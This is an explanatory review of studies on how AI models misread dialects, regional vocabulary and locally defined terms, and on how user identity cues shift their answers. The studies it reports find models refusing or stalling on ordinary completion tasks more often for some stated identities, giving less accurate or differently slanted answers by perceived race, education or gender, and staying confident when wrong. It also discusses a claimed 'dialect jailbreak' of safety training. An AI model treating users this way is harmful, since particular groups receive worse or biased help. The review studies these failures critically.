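Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026), in *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, digitised a 1966 dictionary of the dialect of Mainz, in western Germany. They gave 12 open models 1,851 words from it, told them the words came from the Mainz dialect, and asked them to define each one in Standard German. On average the models got 4.24% right. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, got 6.27%, and a model adapted for German got 4.81%. The same models defined English words correctly 86.89% of the time.

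Llama 3.3 70B also did the scoring, judging whether each definition was equal to the dictionary's. Matching any one of a word's listed meanings was enough. Bui and colleagues checked 100 of these judgements by hand. All 50 rejections were right, as were 46 of the 50 acceptances, so the true scores are probably slightly lower than the published ones. They also found serious errors in 6% of a sample of the digitised entries, far too few to explain the result.

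Models did even worse when they had to produce the dialect word from its meaning. They averaged 0.56%, compared with 58.77% for English, and the best score was 1.51%, from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. Answers had to match the listed spelling exactly, which is harsh for a dialect whose own name has two spellings. Hua and colleagues blamed similarly rigid matching for exaggerated results elsewhere. Some of the failures may be correct words in an unlisted spelling, a problem the definition task doesn't have.

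Adding examples or rules to the prompt made little difference. Llama 3.3 70B's score on definitions rose to 9.24% when the prompt included 50 worked examples with spellings similar to the test word, and to 8.37% when it instead included a list of rules for converting Mainz words into Standard German.

The comparison with English probably exaggerates how much of the gap is due to dialect, because English dominates training text. Standard German words would have been a closer control. The dialect has also lost words since 1966, so some people in Mainz might not know many of the words in the dictionary. The test also included no commercial models, and *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025), which tested models on French idioms from Quebec, concluded that people need a proprietary model if they want it to understand their dialect well. Even so, a commercial model would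 have to score far above 4% to be called competent in the Mainz dialect.

Models seem to rely on a dialect word's resemblance to a standard one. In *Make Every Letter Count*, Litschko, Blaschke and colleagues (2025) tested models on Bavarian with 100,000 human-annotated word pairs and found that the models did best on nouns and on words that look like their Standard German equivalents. Resemblance can also mislead, as with the Mainz word "Aaweiderworschd", which corresponds to the German for "worker's sausage" but means a pickled cucumber.

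A model may also understand a dialect word that it rarely produces. *Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) tested seven small models, none above 8 billion parameters, on 377 Indian and Australian slang expressions, such as "prepone", Indian English for moving an event to an earlier time. The models had to fill the gap in example sentences from which the expression had been removed. They supplied the exact expression 2% of the time, and 4% when told which variety of English to use. When given four options, they chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

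The 2% figure is weak evidence of misunderstanding, because "bring forward" fits a sentence about an earlier meeting just as well as "prepone". Dilsiz and colleagues examined one model's worst answers and found that many kept part of the meaning or tone but used a more general expression. The multiple-choice scores are more informative, and were higher for Indian English (54%) than for Australian English (44%). The earlier work on Nigerian English that Dilsiz and colleagues cite includes tests of paraphrasing and emotion labelling, neither of which isolates the meaning of a single word.

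### One dialect word in an image prompt

A generated picture shows how a model interpreted a word more directly than an associated word does. *DialectGen* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 image and video models with pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "brand new sneakers" and "brand new kicks". The pairs covered African American, British, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. Two speakers of the dialect had to agree that the prompts in a pair meant the same thing and that the dialect version had no other reasonable reading in standard American English. Software then scored how well each picture or video matched the standard prompt, and the researchers calculated the percentage by which the dialect word lowered the score.

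With prompts of about six words or fewer, the score of gpt-image-1, an OpenAI model from 2025, fell by 5% for British words, 12% for Singaporean, 26% for African American and Chicano, and 27% for Indian. The score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an open model, fell by 10% for British words and over 40% for Chicano and Indian words. Longer prompts gave the models more clues and reduced gpt-image-1's average drop from 19% to 11%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small British drops to the larger amount of British English in training data. They also report that the drops correlated with how often the dialect words appeared in that data, as the use-based account of meaning would predict.

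Zhou and colleagues give examples of both kinds of failure. FLUX.1 could not draw a "brinjal". Given the prompt "A man driving his whip", DALL-E Mini did not draw a car, although "whip" means a car in African American English and "driving" makes that sense obvious. They report that models tended to draw the standard American sense of a shared word even when the rest of the prompt made it very unlikely. Their main scores combine the two kinds of word, so the scores don't show which failure is more common.

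Shared words are harder to fix by retraining because a model can lose the standard sense as it learns the dialect one. "Brinjal" carries less of this risk because it has no American sense to lose. Zhou and colleagues trained the part of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that processes the prompt to treat each dialect word like its standard synonym. The average score on dialect prompts rose from 57.8 to 78.0, but the score on prompts that used shared words in their standard American sense fell from 72.8 to 46.3. The score on general prompts fell less, from 75.5 to 67.1. Adding training on the standard senses and on general captions brought the score for shared words back to 71.2, with almost no loss on dialect prompts.

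### Regional meanings in Chinese

*RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,607 multiple-choice questions about Chinese expressions from Mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. In one question, a speaker remembers enjoying a cup of 踢球 in a coffee shop as a child. The characters mean "kick ball", but in Malaysia and Singapore they can refer to Milo, a chocolate malt drink. One of the wrong answers calls the speaker naughty for playing football in the shop.

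Eleven models averaged 31.5% on the Singapore questions, compared with 79.5% for people. On the Taiwan questions, the models averaged 60.9% and people 83.4%. GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, had the highest Singapore score of any model at 57.7%, well below its 81.0% on Mainland China. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost equalled people on Hong Kong (80.8% against 81.5%) but got only 42.7% on Singapore. These scores don't measure word sense alone, because an answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and some questions depended more on knowledge of local institutions than on a word. Scores also varied by country in Spanish. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested ten models and found that they generally scored highest on vocabulary from Spain.

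Zheng and colleagues also asked one of the models, GLM-4-32B, to explain the regional terms in the questions. When it had answered a question wrongly, its explanation was still correct 40% of the time for Singapore questions and 51% of the time for Mainland questions. In these cases the model could define the term but chose the wrong interpretation of the sentence, an error that a vocabulary test alone would have missed.

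### Which mistakes a user would notice

These experiments scored answers against a key and did not ask users what they noticed, so the comparison here is based on reasoning about examples. Users who know a word will probably notice if a model gets the word's meaning wrong. Someone from Mainz who asks where to buy "Bitzelwasser" (sparkling water) and gets an answer about something else will see the problem immediately and can rephrase the question. But a visitor who looks up "Aaweiderworschd" before ordering lunch has no reason to doubt an answer about sausages.

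A wrong sense is usually harder to notice, because the reply can still be coherent. *DialectLLM* (2026) describes a British user who asks a shopping agent to buy red pants in size medium. The user wants underwear, but a model that assumes American English orders trousers. If the agent replies that it has ordered the red pants, the user won't discover the mistake until the parcel arrives. Zhou and colleagues' image test excluded prompts like this one, where both senses are plausible. In their "whip" example, the user can see the mistake by looking at the picture.

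GLM-4-32B's confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers to the Singapore questions were correct. It often gave high probability to wrong answers, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 66 percentage points on average. The questions required it to choose an answer, so the results don't show whether it would have asked for clarification in conversation.

Sometimes users never see how a model interpreted their words. *Constructing a Regional Slang Lexicon for Electricity Demands via Soft-Label Bidirectional Anchoring* (2026) gives the example of 扎实, which means "sturdy" in standard Mandarin but "severe" in complaints to the power company in Yuxi, a city in south-west China. If a model that sorts complaints by urgency used the standard sense, it could put a severe fault low in the queue. The customer would notice only a slow repair, and the staff might see nothing wrong with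 the urgency label.

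## Experiments that put the same request in another dialect or from another user

People usually write to a model in whole sentences, so their dialect shows in grammar as well as vocabulary. For instance, some American dialects use "it" where standard American English uses "there". Suppose a model has a passage about an island's ferry that also mentions a road bridge, and a user asks, "Is there a bridge to the island?" The answer is yes. A second user asks the same question as "Is it a bridge to the island?", and the model takes "it" to mean the ferry and answers no.

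Researchers use paired-prompt tests of whole requests to look for changes like this. They either rewrite a question in a dialect or keep its wording and add information about the user, and they choose questions whose correct answer should stay the same. A changed answer has three possible explanations. The model may have misinterpreted the request, as with the ferry. It may have interpreted the request correctly but treated the user differently, for example by suggesting a lower salary to a Black applicant. Or it may have adapted for a good reason, as when a user's nationality shows which sense of "bonnet" they mean.

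### Exam questions rewritten in dialect

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* used Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites standard American English into other dialects by applying grammatical rules that linguists have recorded for each one. For African American English, it can turn "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". The researchers rewrote three sets of questions in six dialects and left the answer options unchanged. The sets were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions people typed into Google), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects). They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, all from 2023 or 2024.

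The main results cover only questions a model had answered correctly in standard English. On these, accuracy in Singaporean and African American English fell by 5 to 16 points on BoolQ and 7 to 20 on MMLU. (These ranges come from the paper's text, but its results table lists maximum losses of 16.7 and 21.6.) On SciQ, no loss exceeded 4 points.

Selecting questions this way makes the loss look larger, because it leaves out every question that a model got right only in dialect. Across all the rewritten MMLU questions, GPT-4o mini scored 71.5% in standard English and 68.7% in Singaporean English. Out of every 1,000 questions, it got about 80 right only in standard English and about 52 right only in Singaporean English. Gemma 2B lost more than a fifth of its correct answers but gained as many new ones, so its score stayed at 34.1%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so many of its correct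 answers were probably lucky guesses that any rewording might have changed.

Counting both gains and losses, about 13% of GPT-4o mini's answers changed between right and wrong. That is a lot, but without a paraphrase control we can't tell how much of the change was due to dialect. In Yang and colleagues' medical test, which used a different model and different questions, a paraphrase alone changed 14.1% of the answers.

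The researchers also applied one grammatical rule at a time. Three rules caused much of the loss: using "it" for "there", using "y'all" for "you", and leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun. On questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone produced at least 45% of the loss caused by the full set of dialect rules, and 64% to 85% in the American dialects. A reader who doesn't know the dialect could easily misunderstand "it", but "y'all" is much harder to misunderstand, so misreading probably doesn't explain the whole loss.

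For *EnDive* (2025), Gupta, Cheung and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite questions from 12 datasets in African American, Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean English, giving it three example sentences for each dialect. They discarded rewrites that stayed too close to the original and tested five models. Most scores fell, but by very different amounts. In African American English, DeepSeek-V3 lost about 1 point on BoolQ and 29 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The GSM8K loss was only 6 points when the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. More careful arithmetic wouldn't correct a misread problem, so misreading probably didn't cause most of the 29-point loss, although reasoning may also have given the model a chance to correct a misreading.

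Some scores were higher in dialect than in standard English. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini solved 92.07% of the GSM8K problems in Indian English and 88.94% in standard English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.88% on a set of programming tasks in Chicano English and 74.15% in standard English. Chicano grammar is unlikely to account for the 13-point difference, but GPT-4o may have stated some of the tasks more clearly when it rewrote them.

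*Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covered 18 dialects and the English of learners from ten first-language backgrounds, at two levels of skill. The researchers tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, on six datasets. On the three that mainly test knowledge, accuracy fell by an average of 1.3 points in dialect and 10.9 in learner English. On the three that need more reasoning, it fell by an average of 4.7 points in dialect and 22.6 in learner English.

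The loss tended to grow with a dialect's distance from American English, which Lee and colleagues calculated from 235 grammatical features in a linguistic atlas. Similarly, losses for learner English were larger when the learner's first language was one that English speakers find hard to learn, such as Arabic, than when it was French or Italian. The use-based account of meaning predicts this if distant varieties are rarer in training text. But a distant dialect probably also requires more changes to each sentence, and Yang and colleagues found that heavier editing changed more answers even when the edit was only a paraphrase.

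Most of the drop in reasoning accuracy on dialect questions came from one dataset, WinoGrande, in which a model picks one of two options to complete a sentence. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points on WinoGrande and 2 on GSM8K. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on WinoGrande fell from 91.1% to 44.6% when the questions were in elementary learner English. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the rewriting may have made some questions unanswerable, or the model may have replied in a form that the scorer didn't accept.

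*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026) had native speakers or long-term residents of six regions rewrite 400 standard items, making 2,400 dialect versions. Across ten models and four tasks, dialect lowered scores by an average of 2.82 points. Scores fell by 6.17 points for the group of dialects spoken from Quang Binh to Hue, in central Vietnam, but rose by 0.42 for Northern dialects. Standard written Vietnamese is close to the Northern variety, so this also fits the idea that scores drop more for dialects further from the standard. GPT-4o, the only commercial model, had the highest scores and lost about 1 point on average.

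The largest losses were on questions about a passage. The question was in dialect but the passage was still in standard Vietnamese, so a model had to match words across the two. Tran and colleagues chose items likely to contain words that vary by region, which probably makes the average loss larger than it would be in ordinary Vietnamese text.

### Whether speakers write like this

A program, a model or a person translated all these texts from questions in a standard variety, so they don't show how a dialect speaker would have asked the question. Multi-VALUE mainly changes grammar, and its designers deliberately made uncommon features more frequent to test models harder. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples of learner English, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" became "Joe has twice many car Robert". Few learners would make all those mistakes in one short sentence.

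Artificial dialect text can understate the problem. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases* cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which models lost more accuracy on African American English written by people than on the version Multi-VALUE generated. Rules that change only grammar leave out the vocabulary and idioms that a model might also misread.

A more serious problem is that rewriting can change the question. Lee and colleagues used one model to rewrite sentences and another to reject any rewrite that changed the meaning. People who reviewed a sample of 200 accepted rewrites judged that about one in six had changed the meaning, so a different answer to one of those questions may be correct. The average losses in dialect were only 1.3 and 4.7 points, and these errors could account for much of them, although many changes of meaning would leave the correct answer the same.

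Human writers reduced the problem but did not remove it. Reviewers rated 58.4% of the Vietnamese rewrites as fully authentic and 36.6% as partly authentic, and found that 6.5% had lost the original meaning. Native speakers gave *EnDive*'s machine-written text average ratings of at least 6.02 out of 7 for faithfulness, fluency and formality, but they rated only 120 samples.

### Saying who is asking

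When the question stays word for word the same and only the description of the user changes, unfamiliar grammar can't explain a difference in the answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues put short user biographies before factual multiple-choice questions and tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. All three models gave fewer correct answers when the biography described someone with little education or poor English, or someone from outside the United States. The correct answers don't depend on who asks, so the drop in accuracy was not a justified adaptation to the user.

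Haq and Saldías compared prompts that stated the user's identity with prompts written in a dialect. They gave two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, the beginnings of about 2,200 Wikipedia sentences and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In some prompts the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others the user gave no biography, and the instruction was in African American English ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) or standard English. The sentence beginnings were always in standard English.

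Qwen never declined. Gemma failed to complete the task at these rates:

| Group | Identity stated, standard English | No identity stated, instruction in the group's variety |
|---|---|---|
| Black / African American English | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| Singaporean / Singlish | 18.8% | 0.8% |
| White / standard English | 20.7% | 4.5% |

Haq and Saldías describe the low rates in the right-hand column as a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect gets past the model's safety training. The table doesn't support this for African American English, because plain English without a biography had a slightly lower rate, so the biography raised the failures. Singlish had a lower rate than plain English, but each dialect had only one wording of the instruction, and that wording may have caused the difference.

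Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were outright refusals, so almost none were refusals on safety grounds. The rest were replies such as a request for the full prompt, which is a reasonable response to a fragment like "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion". Haq and Saldías answer that the fragments were the same in every condition, so their ambiguity can't explain why some users met this response more often. This is a good argument, since the Black and White biographies differed in a single word and the failure rates differed by 8 points. But that word may have changed how often Gemma read the fragment as an unfinished message, not how cautious it was with the user.

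### Identity carried by earlier conversation

Most people don't state their race before asking a question, so Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, looked for a more natural signal in 8,011 real chatbot conversations whose users had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. They put each conversation before the same set of questions and compared the answers from Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B across groups of users. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or with a salary.

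Differences appeared in all five subjects:

- In medicine, both models were more likely to tell most non-White groups than White users to seek care for the same symptoms, and less likely to tell older people to do so.
- In law, Qwen3 gave Black users answers more favourable to their side of a dispute than it gave White users, and Llama 3 did the same for women compared with men.
- On politically charged facts, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather worse, both models gave more liberal answers to women and Hispanic users and more conservative ones to Black users.
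- Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for a government benefit, although the rules took no account of gender.
- Both suggested lower starting salaries to non-White users, but the largest average difference for any group was only just over $400.

For Llama 3, the answers to Black and White users differed significantly on nearly half of the 102 medical questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. However, Kearney and colleagues chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain, where a small influence has the most effect. For yes-or-no questions, they also compared the probability of "Yes", which can differ significantly between groups without changing the answer a user sees.

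The design can't separate the effect of how people talk from the effect of what they talked about, although the title attributes these differences to how people talk. The earlier conversations covered different topics, many of them controversial, and some users may have stated their identity outright. Nearly all the Black participants came from Africa, so the results for Black users may not apply to African Americans. Neplenbroek and colleagues later found that the topic of the earlier conversation was an important predictor of the advice that followed.

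### Different signals of the same identity

Each of these experiments relies on the assumption that its chosen signal can stand in for the group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested that assumption with 14.8 million prompts built from Kearney and colleagues' questions on health, law and salaries. They signalled race in four ways: a first name, a question in African American English, an earlier conversation, or a statement such as "User is a Black male". The models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, the newest model in any experiment described here.

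For each signal, Tonneau and colleagues recorded how far the answer to each question moved from the one given with no signal, and correlated these shifts between signals. The correlation was about 0.98 when the same kind of signal indicated a Black user and a White user. It was about 0.66 when two different kinds of signal indicated the same group, and only 0.49 between dialect and the other signals. The kind of signal therefore affected the answers more than the race it was supposed to indicate.

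The direction of the apparent bias also depended on the signal. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least one signal favoured Black users while another favoured White users, by margins larger than sampling error. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, for example, some signals made a favourable answer more likely for Black users and others less likely. A researcher who used only one signal would have found a different direction from the majority of signals 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

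Earlier conversations produced little average difference between Black and White users here, which seems to conflict with Kearney and colleagues' results. Both findings may be right, because the studies used different models and even a small difference can be statistically significant with thousands of conversations.

Tonneau and colleagues then asked each model to guess the user's race from the same prompts. GPT-5.2 almost always recognised a stated identity, but it guessed "Black" for only 9.7% of the questions in African American English and fewer than 2% of those that followed a Black user's conversation. OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models, so it was probably responding to the wording itself. In all nine combinations, the answers also varied with the prompt's readability, which dialect and earlier conversation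 both affect.

With the signal and the difficulty of the text held constant, GPT-5.2 suggested a salary about $1,239 higher when it guessed that a user was Black than when it guessed White, and Llama 3.1 suggested one about $427 higher. GPT-5.2's guesses were not significantly linked to its health or legal advice. Tonneau and colleagues note that a model's answer to a direct question about race may not reveal what influences its other answers.

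### Asking about the speaker

The matched-guise technique directly measures judgements of a speaker. Psychologists originally asked listeners to rate the personalities of several recorded speakers, without telling them that some of the voices belonged to the same person. Hofmann and colleagues adapted the technique for language models in a 2024 *Nature* study, giving a model text in African American or standard English and asking about the person who produced it.

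According to Haq and Saldías, language models described African Americans fairly positively when the prompt named the race but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. The gap was widest in the newer models tested, which developers had trained with human feedback. Kearney and colleagues add that models recommended harsher sentences for defendants whose tweets were in African American English. Because the questions concerned the speaker, a model could give a prejudiced answer while understanding every word. The technique doesn't show whether the same prejudice affects a reply about a recipe or a tax form. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also now old.

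Such judgements may come in part from reward models, which score possible replies so that developers can train a language model towards the replies people prefer. Haq and Saldías report that Mire and colleagues (2025) found reward models about 4% less accurate on average with text in African American English. The models often gave such text lower scores and favoured replies in more standard English. Training on these scores could teach a language model to treat the dialect as worse writing, but the finding is about the scores, not their effect on the answers users get.

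A shortage of training text could instead cause misreading. Haq and Saldías cite an estimate by Deas and colleagues that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove it. (Why such filters treat dialect as toxic is a question about contested labels.)

### Telling the explanations apart

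If a question has a fixed correct answer and the rewrite keeps its meaning, justified adaptation can't explain a change in the model's answer. The model may still have misread the question, judged the user differently, or reacted to the new wording as it would to any paraphrase, and only the last of these is measured by a paraphrase control. To test for misreading, a researcher could ask the model to restate each dialect question in standard English. A wrong restatement would be good evidence of misreading, but a correct one would be weaker evidence against it, since GLM-4-32B could often define a regional Chinese term that it had misread in a sentence. Lin and colleagues found that a large gap between dialect and standard English remained even when the prompt had the model translate the dialect first, which suggests that misreading was not the only cause.

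When a description of the user is added to an unchanged question, misread dialect can't explain a different answer. The model may still interpret the question differently, because the description can affect what a word means, as nationality does with "bonnet". The salary questions specify the job, the city and the applicant's experience, and none of those words changes meaning with the applicant's race. A lower figure for a Black applicant is therefore hard to explain except as a different judgement of the user.

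Haq and Saldías tested dialect and stated identity separately, but combining them in the same prompt would be more informative. Suppose a model gets more questions wrong when they are written in African American English. If the increase in errors is the same whether the prompt includes a biography of a Black user, a biography of a White user or no biography, the wording is the more likely cause. If the increase nearly disappears when the biography says that the user is White, the model was probably reacting to the race that the dialect implied.

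None of these experiments can detect justified adaptation, because they use only questions on which every user should get the same answer. Kearney and colleagues had a doctor remove any symptom for which the right advice depended on who the patient was. That makes any remaining difference easier to interpret, but a model that gave every user the same answer would get a perfect score. Kunievsky and Evans propose also checking for sensitivity. A medical test that did so would include questions such as "Which cancer screenings am I due for?" A model that gave a 30-year-old man and a 60-year-old woman the same list would be wrong about at least one of them.

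## Experiments that change the document, the setting or the conversation

In a news report, "tank" usually means a military vehicle, but in many gaming communities it means a player who takes hits to protect the group. Someone who writes in both places uses both meanings, so knowing who the writer is isn't enough to tell which one applies. Researchers have therefore also left out the writer's identity and varied the document the word comes from, the kind of text the model is helping to write, or an earlier sentence in the conversation.

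### When the definition is missing

Many systems that answer questions about long documents first search for a few relevant passages and show the model only those. When Wu and Xiao tried this on commercial contracts, the passages included the definition needed to answer the question only 29% to 44% of the time. In the other cases, the model had to answer without the definition, as GPT-5.6-terra did when it saw the "Trademarks" clause without Exhibit A.

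To measure the effect, researchers had models draft four-option questions about terms with a local meaning. The questions drew on contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, the documentation of a decentralised cryptocurrency exchange, and invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. DeepSeek Flash, GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6 Astra, all current in 2026, answered questions with and without the definition, though not every model answered questions from every source.

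The invented vocabularies give the clearest evidence, because Wu and Xiao chose each term's type before they generated any text. Some terms were common words with a new meaning, some were made-up words, and some were common words in their usual meaning. Without definitions, the models got these shares of 456 questions wrong:

| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word, redefined | 44.2% | 36.5% |
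| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word, usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Guessing among four options would be wrong 75% of the time, so the passages and options must have contained strong clues, even for made-up words. The model has to work from those clues when a word is made up, but it already has a meaning for a familiar word, and here that meaning is wrong. Wu and Xiao say their results fit this explanation, but the three groups of questions may also have differed in difficulty.

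GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors of every type than DeepSeek, but a larger share of its errors were on redefined words (57 of 83, compared with 69 of 130). DeepSeek also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra missed, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated, so asking a second model would be a poor way to check the first.

### Whether the model shows any doubt

These errors matter more because DeepSeek V4 Flash often repeated them. Wu and Xiao found that 40.6% of its first-run errors were the same in all ten repeats, and they call these stable errors. A majority vote over the repeats failed to correct 65% of the errors on redefined words and 43% of the errors on words with their usual meaning, although there were only 21 errors of the second type.

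On 61 of the 229 questions that the model first got wrong, it answered correctly in all ten repeats. The first run was meant to record the model's most probable answer. If that answer was wrong, the correct one had a probability of at most one half, so the chance of ten correct repeats was less than one in a thousand. Something besides chance must have differed between the runs, so the 40.6% is less exact than it looks.

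DeepSeek's stated confidence was no better as a warning. If we pick one wrong answer and one correct answer at random, the wrong one should always have the lower confidence if confidence is a perfect guide, and half the time if it is useless. For familiar words given new meanings, the wrong answer had the lower confidence 46% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. For invented words the figure was 72%, so confidence gave some warning.

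Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a model built to report how confident it is. By the same measure, its confidence picked out the wrong answer 64% of the time without a definition and 82% of the time with one. The signal was therefore weakest when a user would need it most. (The definition also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two figures don't compare the same errors.)

### What the definition repairs

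If missing common ground causes these errors, supplying the missing information should remove them. Giving DeepSeek V4 Flash the source definition raised its accuracy from 70% to 97% on 761 questions about the invented vocabularies. Giving it a short explanation that a model drafted from the source raised accuracy to 95%. Asking DeepSeek to explain the term from its own knowledge before answering raised accuracy only to 71%, because its explanations corrected 86 answers but introduced 79 errors.

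Some of the improvement may come from matching words instead of understanding them. Simply picking the option that shared the most words with the drafted explanation gave the right answer on 69% of the 456 questions. Wu and Xiao looked separately at 180 questions where no option stood out for its word overlap. On these, the source definition still raised accuracy from 62% to 91%, while the model's own explanation lowered it to 54%.

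Errors on real contracts were harder to correct. GPT-5.6-terra answered 1,500 contract questions, chosen to include many difficult ones, and giving it the contract's own definition raised its accuracy only from 79% to 84%. The definitions corrected 163 of its 320 errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Some definitions refer to other parts of a contract, one question depended on a redacted exhibit, and other questions were faulty.

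On a separate set of 671 contract questions built around the definitions, the definitions' original wording raised accuracy from 77% to 98%, while a drafted explanation raised it to only 90%. The repair rate for contracts therefore depends heavily on how the questions are written, and neither set establishes the rate for a lawyer's own questions. On the Reddit glossary questions, the community's own entry raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's accuracy from 66% to 93%, while a drafted explanation raised it to 79%. Paraphrasing a definition can remove the detail needed to answer a question.

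Wu and Xiao tested models on 1,244 human-written items in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%. When the researchers removed the redefinition, both models used the usual meaning about 98% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the new meaning on only 63.0% of the items, so stating a definition does not guarantee that a model will use it.

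### The answer keys and other limits

The study's main weakness is that a model drafted the answer keys. Wu and Xiao had two other models check 20 questions from each source. Both models supported the key on 18 questions about the invented vocabularies, 13 about contracts, 5 about the exchange and 3 from Reddit. One of the researchers then reviewed 27 of these questions, mostly ones on which the checking models disagreed. The reviewer upheld 10 keys, judged 14 questions to be invalid or unsupported by the source, including an invalid one whose only options were the letters A to D, and found 3 borderline.

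The review concentrated on doubtful cases, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the remaining keys are wrong. Removing the 14 bad questions did not change the number of stable errors. The results for invented vocabularies are the most reliable, while Wu and Xiao treat the Reddit and exchange results as exploratory.

The questions also deliberately target the edges of definitions, so they can't show how often a missing definition causes trouble in ordinary work. In two existing tests on contracts, adding definitions improved scores by at most 0.3 points in one and 1.1 points in the other. One of these tests involves finding clauses, which rarely depends on exactly what a defined term covers. Finally, the models had to choose an option and could not search the document or ask for the definition.

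### The same word in a school essay and a video blog

A contract's definitions change what its words mean. The type of text a model is writing has a less obvious effect, because school essays and video scripts can use "cool" or "democratic" without defining them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the type of text changes how models apply such words to countries.

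The researchers gave five models pairs of countries from a set of 15 and asked, for example, which country "has cooler people", "is more democratic" or "has a higher life expectancy". In the neutral version, the model received only the question. In the others, the researchers added a line before and a line after the question, stating that the model was working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script. The model could reason briefly before choosing. They repeated every question 20 times in each setting, with the countries in both orders, and ranked the countries by their wins and losses.

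They then compared the settings two at a time, making ten comparisons for each of the six descriptions. Across the five models, 37% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. The rate was the same for Llama 3.3 70B alone (22 of 60). When the researchers instead paraphrased the question for that model, only 3 of 30 comparisons showed a difference. When they changed the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, 8 of 150 did, about as many as chance would produce. The setting clearly mattered more than the wording, although the researchers tested paraphrases on only one model.

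The number of comparisons out of ten that showed a difference varied by description:

| Model | "Cooler people" | "More democratic" | "Higher life expectancy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Part of the change in the answers about "cool" may reflect a different meaning of the word in a video blog. That could be correct adaptation, because a script for young viewers and an essay for a teacher might well use different standards of coolness. But Claude's ranking on life expectancy, in the last column, also differed between settings in six of ten comparisons. Life expectancy is a number that anyone can look up, and "higher" is not vague, so this difference can't be good adaptation and is hard to explain as a change in what the words mean. Whatever caused it may also have affected the answers about "cool". Trhlik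 and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate a change in the model's own judgement from a change in its guess about what the user expects.

On the subjective descriptions, all five models ranked countries of the Global South (broadly, the poorer regions of the world) higher than their average across settings in the video-blog setting, and lower than that average in the neutral setting. Researchers usually measure a default reading by asking a bare question, as in the neutral setting. These results suggest that a bare question also influences the answer and is not a neutral baseline.

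### Requests for simple language

GPT-4o mini's definition of "bat" listed several meanings, including the animal and the sports equipment, but its simplified definition mentioned only the animal. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, measured how often this happens. They asked five models from 2024 and 2025 to explain English words that each have clearly different senses, requesting a definition, a definition "in simple language", or an explanation "like I am 5 years old".

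Depending on the model, 90–97% of replies to the plain request gave more than one meaning. The share fell to 61–82% when the request asked for simple language and to 9–33% when it asked for an answer for a five-year-old. A stricter score counted a reply as complete only if it gave every sense, said that there were others, or asked which one the user meant. By that measure, 69–84% of replies were complete with the plain request, 22–44% with simple language and 1–16% for a five-year-old. GPT-4o mini scored the replies, and in a sample its judgments matched one researcher's 93% of the time on the number of meanings and 86% of the time on whether the reply acknowledged others.

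The models could give the other senses, since they did so when nobody asked for simplicity. When asked for simple language, they usually kept the more common sense. For a real five-year-old, the animal alone may be the best explanation of "bat", but the completeness score treats that answer as a failure. The omission is more serious for adults learning English who read "bat" in a report of a cricket match and ask for a simple explanation. They need the less common sense, and the reply doesn't indicate that it exists.

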